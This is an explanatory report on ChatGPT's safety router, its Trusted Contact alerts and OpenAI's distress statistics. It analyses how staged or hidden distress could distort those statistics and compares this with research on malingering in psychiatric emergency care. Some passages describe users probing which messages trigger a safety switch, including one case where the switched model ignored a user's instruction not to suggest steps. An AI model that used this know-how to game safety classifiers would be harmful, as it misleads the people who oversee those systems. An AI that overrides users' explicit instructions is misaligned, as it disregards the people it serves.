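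OpenAI has only a small financial reason for a random check. The Media Leader cites an Axios report that the company expects $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026. That is about $2 for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users, although users who see ads must bring in more. At $2 each, the 14,000 adults who kept the label in the first version of the example would cost OpenAI about $28,000 a year. The stronger reason is that OpenAI uses the same age model to decide which teenagers get protection.

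## ChatGPT switches models when a conversation turns emotional

A remark about grief in ChatGPT can switch the model as well as remove the ads. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some emotional messages to a different model from the one the user had chosen. OpenAI has described how this works, and users have complained about it at length. Some of them trigger the switch on purpose to find out what causes it, but there don't seem to be any published accounts of anyone faking distress to get the other model.

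### How the switch works

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT got a router, a system that decides which model answers each message. Easy questions went to a fast chat model and hard ones to a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before it replies. On September 2, OpenAI announced that it would soon also use the router for safety. If the system detected signs of acute distress, a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking would reply, "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI said it chose reasoning models because they had followed its safety guidelines more consistently in tests and were harder to manipulate.

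Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on September 27 that testing had started. In the statement that Willison (2025) quotes, he wrote that ChatGPT might switch models when conversations touch on "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers more than acute distress. He also wrote that the new model could be "a reasoning model or GPT-5".

Suppose a user has selected GPT-4o, an older model that many people liked for its warm tone, to help plan a birthday party. They mention that it will be the first since their mother died. The system classifies this message as sensitive, so GPT-5 writes the reply. When the user then asks about cakes, GPT-4o answers again, because the system routes each message separately. ChatGPT doesn't announce the switch, but Turley said it would name the active model if asked. The Decoder reported in August that users could also hover over the Regenerate button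 to see which model had answered.

The switch therefore wears off by itself, unlike fallback from Fable.

### When distress led to a better model

Under the September plan, a user could in principle get a more capable model by sounding distressed. Paying users had little reason to try, because they could select GPT-5 Thinking from the model picker. Free users didn't have the picker when GPT-5 launched and rarely got a reasoning model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the router had raised the use of reasoning models among free users from under 1% to 7%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

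The trick would have been clumsy even for free users. Someone working through a tax problem over ten messages would have had to add a distressed remark to each one, and the model would probably have spent part of every answer on the remark. Asking a harder question would have been simpler, since the router also sent hard questions to a reasoning model.

It is also unclear how many emotional messages reached a reasoning model. On September 28, a user called Lex recorded switches to a model labeled "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI had not documented. The name suggests a chat model with stricter rules rather than one that reasons for longer.

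On October 3, six days after Turley's statement, OpenAI changed which model receives sensitive messages. According to its *Model Release Notes*, those from people using GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model would now go to GPT-5 Instant, the fast default model. OpenAI said an updated Instant handled these messages as well as GPT-5 Thinking and more quickly. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), from later that month, describes the same arrangement.

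The published scores support only part of that explanation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the share of replies in which a grading model found nothing that OpenAI's policies disallow. For users with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, Instant's score rose from 0.273 to 0.926 with the update. For unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT, it rose from 0.507 to 0.976. OpenAI built these tests around cases its models had handled badly, so the old version failed much less often in ordinary use than in the tests. The addendum gives no scores for GPT-5 Thinking, so it can't show that the updated Instant was as good as Thinking.

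After the change, a free user who faked distress would get the model that already answered most of their messages. Faking distress could also backfire, because adding a sad remark to a hard question might send it to Instant when the router would otherwise have chosen a reasoning model. OpenAI gave speed and quality as its reasons and didn't mention people faking distress, so the weaker incentive to fake it may be a by-product.

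Some users still reported switches to a reasoning model after October. In a Reddit question session about GPT-5.1, people who had selected GPT-4o complained of replies marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini", according to The Decoder. This might be separate from the switching in emotional conversations. The Decoder had reported in September that ChatGPT seemed to use a second model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", for requests that might be illegal. Both names include "mini", which usually means a smaller and cheaper model, so users would gain little from triggering a switch to either one.

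### Routing in late 2026

ChatGPT seems to have stopped switching models for distressed free users in December 2025. OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT release notes* on December 11 that people on the free and Go plans would get GPT-5.2 Instant by default, without automatic switching to a reasoning model. They could still select Thinking from a menu, so they no longer needed to trigger a switch to reach a reasoning model.

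The Decoder, citing WIRED, adds that the change also meant ChatGPT no longer forwarded these users' distressed messages. OpenAI justified this by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks. The main motive for the rollback may have been commercial. A source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer.

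Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router, but it is unclear whether it still switches models when users are distressed as of late 2026. OpenAI has replaced its models several times since then, including in October 2026, when it introduced GPT-6 Sol for paying users' chats and GPT-6 Luna for the free and Go plans. OpenAI's more recent descriptions of its safety work are about how it trains the models. In May 2026, it described teaching ChatGPT to calm a conversation down and to withhold dangerous details when earlier messages suggest a risk. It reported results for GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, and didn't mention switching to another model.

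If the default model does all of this itself, sounding distressed no longer gets the user a different model. It can still change the tone and length of the answer, but the user sees no label indicating the change.

A changed model label is also weak evidence of a safety switch. In *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, a user on OpenAI's forum describes selecting one model and getting an older one for every reply. The user's exported data listed both names but included no reason for the switch, and a safety rule seems unlikely to apply to every message for eight days. OpenAI also moves some paying users to a smaller model when they reach their usage limits.

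### What changed in the replies

Users mostly report changes in tone. In *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a forum user complains that the switch changed the "tone, depth, intensity, and expressive quality" of emotional and creative conversations. In the GPT-5.1 session, some people compared the newer models to a therapist trying too hard to keep emotional distance.

Another forum post, *Is ChatGPT too restrictive on safety issues?*, describes a reply that was longer and followed instructions less closely. The user was discussing a danger on Scratch, a programming site for children, and had explicitly told ChatGPT not to suggest any steps. The message went to the thinking model, which replied with a long list of steps, such as reporting projects and avoiding external links. The user had mentioned that the activity might be illegal, so the message may have taken the second route rather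 than the one for distress.

None of these people compared the models' answers to the same message without knowing which model wrote which. Someone already annoyed to see "GPT-5 used" under a reply may well find the reply colder. *Empathy Is Not What Changed (2026)* gives some reason to suspect this, because it compared the model generations and found no loss of empathy, even though users had called GPT-4o's successors "cold," "robotic," and "soulless." That comparison doesn't show how the switched replies read, since a model may answer differently when the router sends it only the sensitive messages.

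Someone who finds ChatGPT too eager to please might prefer a cooler tone. They can get one without inventing a crisis, because OpenAI added settings in December 2025 that adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm.

### Which messages set off the switch

*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) gives the most detailed record of the triggers. Lex collected 48 exchanges with ChatGPT, which played a persona Lex had named Nexus. The metadata for each reply showed which model had written it. Lex then took the messages sent to gpt-5-chat-safety and sorted them by intent with DeepSeek V3.1, a language model running on Lex's own computer.

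The switched messages included a pleased remark to Nexus and a question about how Nexus's opinion differed from the language model's. Lex also found that "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with GPT-5, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model.

This is close to a paired test, which compares the answers to the same request with and without the trigger. However, the second message adds both praise and a name, so it's unclear which of them mattered. The messages also came at different points in a conversation, and earlier messages may have affected the routing. The result could also be due to chance. If the router switched half of Lex's messages at random, a single pair would come out this way one time in four (0.5 × 0.5).

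Lex could have separated these explanations by sending four versions of the request, 20 times each in new chats: plain, with praise, with the name, and with both. Comparing how often each version caused a switch would show whether praise or the name affected switching.

A few of Lex's logged examples are enough to show that a cheerful message could set off a switch that OpenAI had first announced for acute distress, and The Decoder reports that other users got similar results. In the GPT-5.1 session, people mentioned complaints about work and fictional violence in Dungeons & Dragons as triggers. Lex calls the evidence "irrefutable" and concludes that the router polices any emotional relationship with the chatbot. That conclusion is too strong for 48 exchanges by one person with one persona. Lex also couldn't see how OpenAI's classifier worked, so the explanations of why each message set off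 the switch are guesses based on its wording.

A count of switched messages would therefore have been a poor measure of distress even if nobody had faked distress. A user who wanted the switch could also probably have caused it with a compliment, without pretending to be in trouble.

### The protest against the switch

Most people who wrote about the router wanted to avoid it. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes paying customers who were angry that OpenAI overrode their choice of model without letting them opt out. Those who had chosen GPT-4o for its warmth particularly objected because the router replaced it in the emotional conversations where they valued it most.

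Their complaints became part of a larger protest called Keep4o. The protest began in August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and restored it after objections, and grew again before OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6,270 accounts on X. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 5,746, or 10%, called for an end to routing, safety restrictions or similar changes to how the model behaved.

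The figure is approximate because GPT-4o mini classified the posts, and Wu hasn't yet checked how reliably it identified users' demands. The category also includes complaints about matters other than routing. More importantly, people who liked the switch were unlikely to post under a hashtag for saving GPT-4o, and Wu had no category for them. The study is good evidence that many users disliked the router, but not that nobody wanted it.

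The closest example of someone deliberately triggering a safety behavior for enjoyment predates the router. *The GPT-4o Shock (2025)* quotes a comment by a Japanese user who recalls pushing ChatGPT until it showed a red warning. The user expected a ban and typed a dramatic farewell, then laughed with the chatbot about the false alarm when no ban came. The user calls the night "strangely fun". The user enjoyed setting off the warning but got no other benefit from it, such as a different model.

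The switch was easy to cause, so the lack of reports probably means people gained little from it, although satisfied users may have stayed silent here too.

### Testers as a source of false signals

Lex and the others who mapped the router were only testing it, but OpenAI's systems could still have recorded their messages as sensitive conversations. A few curious people can produce many such records because they repeat a message with small changes until one version triggers the switch.

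Organizations that test safety features do this with much more serious messages. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents. Fowler describes one tester who posed as a 13-year-old and spent 15 minutes writing about cutting herself. Others continued for up to an hour. OpenAI did not alert the parents in any of these tests.

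This is worrying for real teenagers, but OpenAI's systems may still have flagged the accounts. Trained reviewers check such cases before OpenAI alerts a parent, and they may have decided against an alert. In that case, OpenAI's records could list a dozen fictional teenagers as being in danger.

A dozen testers' accounts would make no visible difference to OpenAI's weekly estimates of users in distress, which cover all of ChatGPT, but they could matter in a smaller count. If they were among 100 parent-linked accounts that reached human review in a week, they would make up 12% of the cases.

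This problem is easier to fix than staging, because testers have no reason to hide what they did. After the test, they could give OpenAI a list of their accounts so that it could remove the data from its statistics and training data. They shouldn't share the list before the test, since OpenAI might then treat those accounts differently.

### Trusted Contact sends an alert to a real person

Switching models affects only the user, but since May 2026 a conversation about self-harm can also lead to a message to a friend or relative. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user name another adult to receive these messages. The contact has a week to accept the invitation, and either person can end the arrangement later.

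If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with that person and suggests how to begin. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation, and OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour. If the reviewers agree the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short email, text message or notification in the app. The message says self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way and encourages the contact to check in, but it includes none of the conversation.

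The alert is meant to protect users in danger, but someone could stage a crisis to get attention from a particular person. A user might, for instance, want a worried call from a former partner without having to ask for one. They could text that person themselves, but an alert from OpenAI may seem more convincing because it appears to come from an independent observer. Someone who borrows an unlocked phone could also trigger the alert as a cruel joke. There don't seem to be any published reports of either.

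The design makes both harder. The contact must have agreed in advance, and the reviewers can stop an alert if the conversation is obviously a joke or a scene from a novel. A well-acted crisis would be much harder to recognize as fake. The reviewers also have good reason to send the alert when in doubt, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed suicide risk.

Staged cases would also take up the reviewers' time. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the team can review 20 cases an hour and normally receives 15. If people staged another 10 an hour, the backlog would grow by 5 cases every hour. After eight hours, 40 cases would be waiting, and an alert for someone in real danger would take about two hours longer.

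## OpenAI's weekly estimates of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many people show signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT in a given week. Anyone who fakes a crisis to avoid ads or get another model could be counted in such estimates. OpenAI's rates and warnings are public, but the rates of faking in the examples are invented.

### The published rates

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
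|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide-related rate for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the rate for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) converts the suicide-related rate into about 1.2 million people and the psychosis rate into slightly fewer than 600,000. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* gives a total of "roughly three million", apparently by adding all three rates, which sum to 0.37%, or 2.96 million people. OpenAI notes that the categories overlap, so this total probably counts some people more than once. With as much overlap as possible,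 the total would be 1.2 million.

The weekly estimate also doesn't show how many people are affected over a longer period. If 1.2 million people wrote about suicide each week, the total over four weeks could range from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to 4.8 million, if they were all different.

OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly. It expects the estimates to change as it refines its definitions and methods and as users' behavior changes, so later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. It also accepts some false positives, because a system strict enough to avoid them would miss too many genuine cases. It doesn't give the system's precision or recall, or say whether it subtracts expected false positives before publishing a rate.

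Without that subtraction, a system that wrongly flagged one in 2,000 users would add about 400,000 people to the estimate, a third of the reported 1.2 million.

There is little earlier data to compare the rates with. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

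### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI doesn't seem to have updated the rates. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by October 2026, so 0.15% would now be 1.8 million people. But the rate may have changed too, since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of new users and several new models.

OpenAI's newer results mostly measure how well ChatGPT responds. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that safe responses had improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a set of tests developed with more than 80 mental health experts. The tests cover everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. The company includes them in the safety report for its current models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The tests can show whether a model handles a crisis well, but they don't estimate how many users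 are in crisis.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates rates in ordinary traffic for the model's replies, not for users. OpenAI took recent conversations with identifying details removed, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labeled the results automatically. It estimated, for example, that about 0.056% of replies might break its harassment policy. OpenAI calls the method experimental and warns of "significant biases" in some of the estimates.

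In October 2026, OpenAI also published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese article based on Reuters reporting, teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average. When ChatGPT suggested a break, nearly half of them stopped within five minutes. OpenAI presents this as a sign that the reminders work, although some would have stopped anyway. The article gives no rate of distress.

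### How staging would change the rate

The share of users whom OpenAI's system flags in a week can be written as

reported rate = Rg + qs + f

g is the share of users who are genuinely in distress, and R is the system's recall. s is the share of users who stage a trigger, and q is the chance that the system flags them. f is the share of users flagged through accidental false alarms.

Suppose the system flags every genuine case and every staged one, and makes no accidental errors, so R and q are 1 and f is 0. Suppose also that 0.05% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users stage a suicidal remark. Then 400,000 of the 1.2 million flagged users are staging, and the genuine rate is 0.10% instead of 0.15%. The table shows the effect of doubling the number of users who stage such remarks.

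| | At first | After staging doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine users | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Users who stage a trigger | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| Total flagged | 1,200,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Reported rate | 0.15% | 0.20% |
| Precision | 67% | 50% |

The reported rate rises by a third, but no more people are in distress than before. Someone who saw only the two rates might reasonably conclude that ChatGPT was making its users suicidal.

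Staging has such a large effect because genuine cases are rare. In the example, only one user in 2,000 stages a trigger at first. If 10% of users already asked for recipes and the same number of people pretended to want one, the rate would rise to 10.05% and nobody would notice. The effect on the suicide estimate is also small if staging is much rarer. If one user in 100,000 did it, that would be 8,000 people, less than 1% of those flagged.

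Comparing the user rate with the message rate might reveal some staging. OpenAI's definition seems to count a user after a single conversation with explicit signs, so a person who fakes one remark counts as much as a person who writes about suicide every night. Suppose 800,000 genuine users each send 20 flagged messages a week, and 400,000 people who stage a trigger each send two. If the number of people staging triggers doubles, the number of flagged users rises by 33%, but the number of flagged messages rises by only about 5%, from 16.8 million to 17.6 million. But a real increase in people who mention suicide only once would look the same, and somebody who wants every chat to be free of ads would send many more than two flagged messages.

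A better test would compare countries, because OpenAI introduced ads in them at different times. The company could check whether its distress rate rose when ads arrived in a country and stayed flat in similar countries without them. Ads are unlikely to make many people suicidal within a few weeks, so a sudden rise only where ads had appeared would suggest that users were staging distress. Outsiders can't make this comparison because OpenAI hasn't published rates by country.

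### How staging would change the failure rate

OpenAI also estimates how often ChatGPT's replies in these conversations fall short of the company's standards. Users who stage distress can distort this estimate even if the model stays the same.

Continuing the example, suppose OpenAI checks one reply per flagged user, and that replies fail in 9% of genuine cases and 1% of staged ones. At first, there are 72,000 failures in genuine cases and 4,000 in staged ones, which together are 6.3% of 1.2 million replies. After staging doubles, there are 80,000 failures among 1.6 million replies, or 5.0%. The model seems to have improved because the failure rate fell by about a fifth, but 72,000 people in real distress still get a bad reply.

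ChatGPT may fail less often when the trigger is staged than when the crisis is real. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards many messages later. A person who only wants the side effect would probably write one short, unmistakable remark, which is easier to handle correctly than a real crisis in which someone may talk for hours and only hint at it.

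Staging could also make the model look worse. If someone adds a suicidal remark to a question about running shoes, ChatGPT might answer the question and ignore the remark, which OpenAI would presumably count as a failure. If this happened in 15% of staged cases, the measured failure rate would rise from 11% to 12% as staging doubled, and OpenAI would think the model had become slightly worse.

Staged triggers are much less likely to explain large improvements. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its changes had reduced unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%. In the example, about 4.5 million people, 11 times as many as at first, would have to stage triggers to produce the same drop without any improvement in the model. The reported distress rate would more than quadruple, to about 0.66%, and OpenAI would surely notice. Staging is more likely to create or hide a change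 of a few percent.

OpenAI can avoid much of this problem by comparing two models at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports early results from A/B tests, which give different groups of users different versions of a product. If OpenAI assigns users at random, about the same share of each group should be staging distress, so a rise in staging can't make one model look better than the other.

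Staging can still hide part of a real improvement. Suppose a new model reduces failures in genuine cases from 9% to 6%, while failures in staged cases stay at 1%. If a third of the cases are staged, the overall rate falls from 6.3% to 4.3%, so an improvement of three percentage points looks like two. If half are staged, it looks like one and a half. The smaller difference is harder to detect in A/B tests, which already have wide error bars because bad replies in sensitive situations are rare.

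### Hard test conversations

Because genuine cases are rare, OpenAI supplements live traffic by testing each model on deliberately hard conversations. On more than 1,000 such conversations about self-harm and suicide, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version.

If both models get the same conversations in these tests, a change in the mix of users, such as a rise in staging on ChatGPT, can't affect the comparison. In the earlier example, the tests would correctly show that the model had not improved, even though the live failure rate had fallen from 6.3% to 5.0%.

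OpenAI's results on hard tests can't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reports that OpenAI admits ChatGPT fails to direct people to resources such as crisis helplines 9% of the time. That figure seems to come from the hard tests, where 91% of replies were satisfactory. Applying it to 1.2 million people would wrongly suggest that 108,000 users a week get no such help. The tests also cover all of the behavior OpenAI wants in these conversations, so a reply could fail for reasons other than leaving out crisis resources.

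Staged conversations could still get into the tests, because OpenAI bases some of them on real usage. If models rarely fail in staged conversations, choosing cases that models handled badly would keep many staged ones out. In the example, staged conversations make up a third of those flagged but only 4,000 of the 76,000 failures, or about 5%. If models instead failed in 15% of staged conversations, these would make up 45% of the failures, and choosing the hardest conversations would bring more of them into the tests.

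Many of the test conversations also seem too elaborate for users to have staged casually. OpenAI describes them as typically very long, with bad replies from earlier models, and few people would write that much to avoid an ad. OpenAI has since added tests in which a simulated user responds to whatever the model writes. Ordinary users can't add staged triggers to these tests, but the simulated user's distress is also staged and may not read like a real person's.

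Live measurements are still needed because a fixed set of conversations can't show a change in how people use ChatGPT. The two methods sometimes give different results. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly worse than its predecessor on the hard tests for emotional reliance but did better with real users, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the live result. A model can easily improve in common situations while getting worse in extreme ones, so this difference doesn't suggest staging.

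### Clinicians' ratings

OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate more than 1,800 replies in serious mental health situations. Among the 630 about suicide and self-harm, they found 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

Their judgment is a useful check because OpenAI uses language models to grade many of its tests. In *CounselBench* (2025), Li, Yao and colleagues worked with 100 mental health professionals to evaluate answers to real patients' questions. In the paper's follow-up experiments, language models used as graders consistently overrated the answers and missed safety concerns that the professionals had noticed.

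Automated grading can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on OpenAI's test for hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI investigated and found that the low score was due to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow. OpenAI might not have investigated if a similar grading error had made the score too high.

The clinicians who rated replies from OpenAI's models agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. Two people who each labeled half of the replies undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time, so a small difference between models could depend on who rated the replies.

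The clinicians judged the quality of ChatGPT's reply without judging whether the user was sincere. ChatGPT should offer support to someone who convincingly claims to be suicidal, even if the claim later turns out to be false, so a reply could get a perfect rating whether or not the user belonged in the weekly estimate.

People could instead look for staging by reading flagged conversations, but they couldn't read them all. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. From a random sample of 400 flagged conversations, reviewers could estimate the share that were recognizably staged to within about five percentage points, though they would miss well-acted crises.

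### People who hide their distress

There is no public evidence that staging is common enough to affect OpenAI's estimates. Psychiatrists have measured how often patients stage suicide threats in hospitals, but a patient who wants a bed has a much stronger motive than a user who wants a chat without ads.

The timing also makes it unlikely that faked distress had a large effect on the October 2025 rates. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT more than three months later, so nobody could have been faking distress to avoid them. The router had been switching models in emotional conversations for only about a month, and most people who wrote about it wanted to avoid the switch. A new estimate would be more vulnerable to faked distress.

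Meanwhile, people who hide their distress make the count too low. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study of adults who use generative AI. Slightly more than half of those with severe psychological distress did not turn to it for help. OpenAI can't count people who never mention their distress to ChatGPT, however good its classifier is. The study doesn't show how many suicidal users OpenAI misses, though, because severe distress is a broader category and some people may mention suicidal thoughts without asking for help.

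The classifier can also miss people who write about their distress. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block content because a classifier had rated it less serious than it was. The weekly estimates may come from a different system, but it would have similar difficulty with indirect language.

Some users may hide their distress because of the side effects. A user who wants to keep talking to GPT-4o, or who worries that OpenAI will alert a relative, has a reason to avoid the word "suicide". The same safety behavior could therefore cause the count to include people who are pretending and omit people who are in danger.

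On the other hand, some people tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. One case doesn't show how common this is, but OpenAI's data may include people who are missing from medical records.

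Measures that exclude staged cases can easily exclude genuine ones too. For example, OpenAI could count only users who mention suicide repeatedly over several weeks. That would exclude someone who faked a single remark, but also someone who mentioned a real plan once. Parental alerts may already have a similar weakness. When the Youth AI Safety Institute tested them, only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts. OpenAI replied that most of the tests had probably ended before the alerts became active, which can take hours after a parent links an account. According to 凤凰网, the testers answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough.

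Hidden and staged distress can offset each other in OpenAI's estimates. Suppose 0.20% of users are really suicidal, but half of them never mention it to ChatGPT. The system then detects 0.10%, and another 0.05% are staging, so OpenAI reports 0.15%, which is too low. If staging doubles, the reported rate rises to 0.20% and matches the true rate by coincidence. But half of the people flagged are pretending, half of those in danger are still missed, and the reported increase comes entirely from staging.

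## Suicide threats made to obtain a hospital bed

Hospitals dealt with staged distress long before chatbots did. A psychiatric ward that admits someone to keep them safe also gives them a bed and regular meals, so people with nowhere to sleep have a reason to say they are suicidal. Researchers have surveyed both doctors and patients about how often people stage distress this way, and their studies are fairly direct evidence that it happens.

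*Malingering in the Emergency Setting* (Zwick, Sharp et al., 2021) describes a 50-year-old man who came to an emergency department saying he heard voices. He told the triage nurse he wasn't suicidal. While waiting for a room, he went back and said he was, and staff took him to a room for immediate evaluation. When they asked where he stayed at night, he answered, "emergency rooms." The psychiatric team found near-daily emergency visits in his records and strongly suspected he was faking. They discharged him, and he didn't return for a month.

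His changed answer is weak evidence by itself, since people who are suicidal may also deny it at first. The team relied on his records and on the mismatch between his behavior and the severe voices he reported.

### Malingering, secondary gain and contingent suicidality

Malingering means inventing or grossly exaggerating symptoms to get an external benefit, such as shelter, drugs or time off work. Psychiatrists call this benefit secondary gain. StatPearls (2024), a medical reference work, contrasts malingering with factitious disorder, in which people fake symptoms because they want to be treated as patients. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual doesn't classify malingering as a mental illness.

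Contingent suicidality is a threat of suicide tied to a demand, as when a patient says they will kill themselves unless the hospital admits them. The threat can be sincere. *Discharging your patients who display contingency-based suicidality* (2014), an advice article for psychiatrists, warns that these patients often have a chronically raised risk of suicide because of addiction, mood disorders or earlier attempts. Secondary gain, such as a bed and meals, doesn't imply that a patient is lying, because patients in real danger receive the same things.

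### How often doctors suspect faking

In *Feigned psychiatric symptoms in the emergency room*, Yates, Nordquist and Schultz-Ross (1996) surveyed psychiatrists about 227 emergency patients. The psychiatrists strongly or definitely suspected 13% of them of faking symptoms. Rumschik and Appel (2019) reported a higher figure, 20%, from a month at a psychiatric emergency department in lower Manhattan. The psychiatrists there reported their suspicions anonymously, for 94% of possible patients, according to Simpson (2018) in *Emergency Psychiatry*. Suicidal thoughts were the symptom they most often believed to be fake, in 58% of suspected cases.

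Simpson points out that some patients may have come several times that month, which could make malingering look more common than it is. For example, if the same five people made all 20 of the suspicious visits out of 100, and everyone else came once, only 5 of 85 people (6%) are under suspicion.

Doctors' suspicions can also be wrong. In the Manhattan study, the hospital admitted 4% of the suspected malingerers and 48% of the other patients. This difference doesn't confirm the suspicions, because a doctor who thinks a patient is faking has less reason to admit them.

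Park, Costello and colleagues (2021) used a stricter standard and got a lower rate. In *Race, health, and socioeconomic disparities associated with malingering in psychiatric patients*, they searched the charts of an urban emergency department for documented evidence of malingering and estimated that 5.6–7.1% of psychiatric patients were malingering.

### How often patients admit it

Two small studies relied on patients' own reports. In *Prevalence of Malingering in Inpatient Suicide Ideators and Attempters* (Rissmiller, Wayslow and colleagues, 1998), 4 of 40 patients in an urban hospital said they had faked suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt for an external benefit. In *Prevalence of malingering in suicidal psychiatric inpatients* (Rissmiller and colleagues, 1999), 50 patients anonymously rated how much they had exaggerated or lied to staff about being suicidal, and six reported doing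 so.

| Study | Patients | Measure | Share faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yates and colleagues | Psychiatric emergency patients | Strong or definite suspicion | 13% |
| Rumschik and Appel | Psychiatric emergency patients | Strong or definite suspicion | 20% |
| Park and colleagues | Psychiatric emergency patients | Evidence in the chart | 5.6–7.1% |
| Rissmiller and colleagues, 1998 | People admitted as suicidal | Patient's own report | 10% |
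| Rissmiller and colleagues, 1999 | People admitted as suicidal | Patient's own report | 12% |

The first three rows cover any faked psychiatric symptom, while the last two cover only faked suicidality. In the two surveys combined, 10 of 90 patients (11%) reported faking. With so few patients, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 20%. Some may have denied faking for fear of losing the bed. Others may have been in real danger when they arrived and later played it down, out of embarrassment or to get home sooner.

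The 1998 study also tested whether professionals could recognize the fakers. A psychiatrist and a psychologist, who didn't know the patients' answers, rated how suspicious each patient seemed. Both caught all four fakers, a recall of 100%, but they were no better than chance at clearing the others. If "chance" means that a rater suspected half of the 36 patients who denied faking, the rater would have suspected 22 people, of whom only four were fakers, a precision of 18%. With only four cases, the true recall could be as low as 40%.

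The second study used a standard personality questionnaire with three validity scales, which are meant to identify people who answer dishonestly or carelessly. Scores on these scales had no association with patients' own reports of faking.

Comparing the two kinds of study suggests that doctors miss many patients who fake convincingly. At the Manhattan rates, a department that sees 1,000 patients would admit 8 of the 200 it suspects of malingering and 384 of the other 800. These suspected patients would make up 2% of admissions, compared with the 11% of patients in the surveys who said they had faked. However, the surveys took place about 20 years earlier and included only people admitted as suicidal, and these differences may explain part of the gap.

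### Why hospital records are unreliable

In the study by Yates and colleagues, psychiatrists strongly suspected about 30 of the 227 patients of malingering, but gave none of them malingering as the primary diagnosis and confronted fewer than half of those they suspected. A count of malingering diagnoses would therefore have found very few of these cases.

Appel gives several reasons for this in Undark's *The Malingering Pandemic* (2019). Doctors fear liability if they turn away someone who says they are in distress, and a vague diagnosis such as "adjustment disorder" gives them more legal protection. Many insurers also refuse to pay for time spent on patients whom doctors label malingerers. A hospital may therefore lose money if it records its suspicions, but if it leaves them out, its statistics will count staged cases as ordinary illness.

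Doctors don't apply the malingering label evenly. *The Diagnosis of Malingering in General Hospitals in the United States* (Punko, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2024) analyzed hospital stays from 2019 and found that Black patients made up 26.8% of those diagnosed with malingering but 14.9% of all patients. The researchers suspect bias, although they also consider that poorer patients may know fewer ordinary ways to get help. Park and colleagues likewise found that suspected malingerers were more likely to be Black or homeless. Counts based on doctors' judgments may therefore partly reflect which patients doctors distrust.

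### Wanting a bed and being in danger

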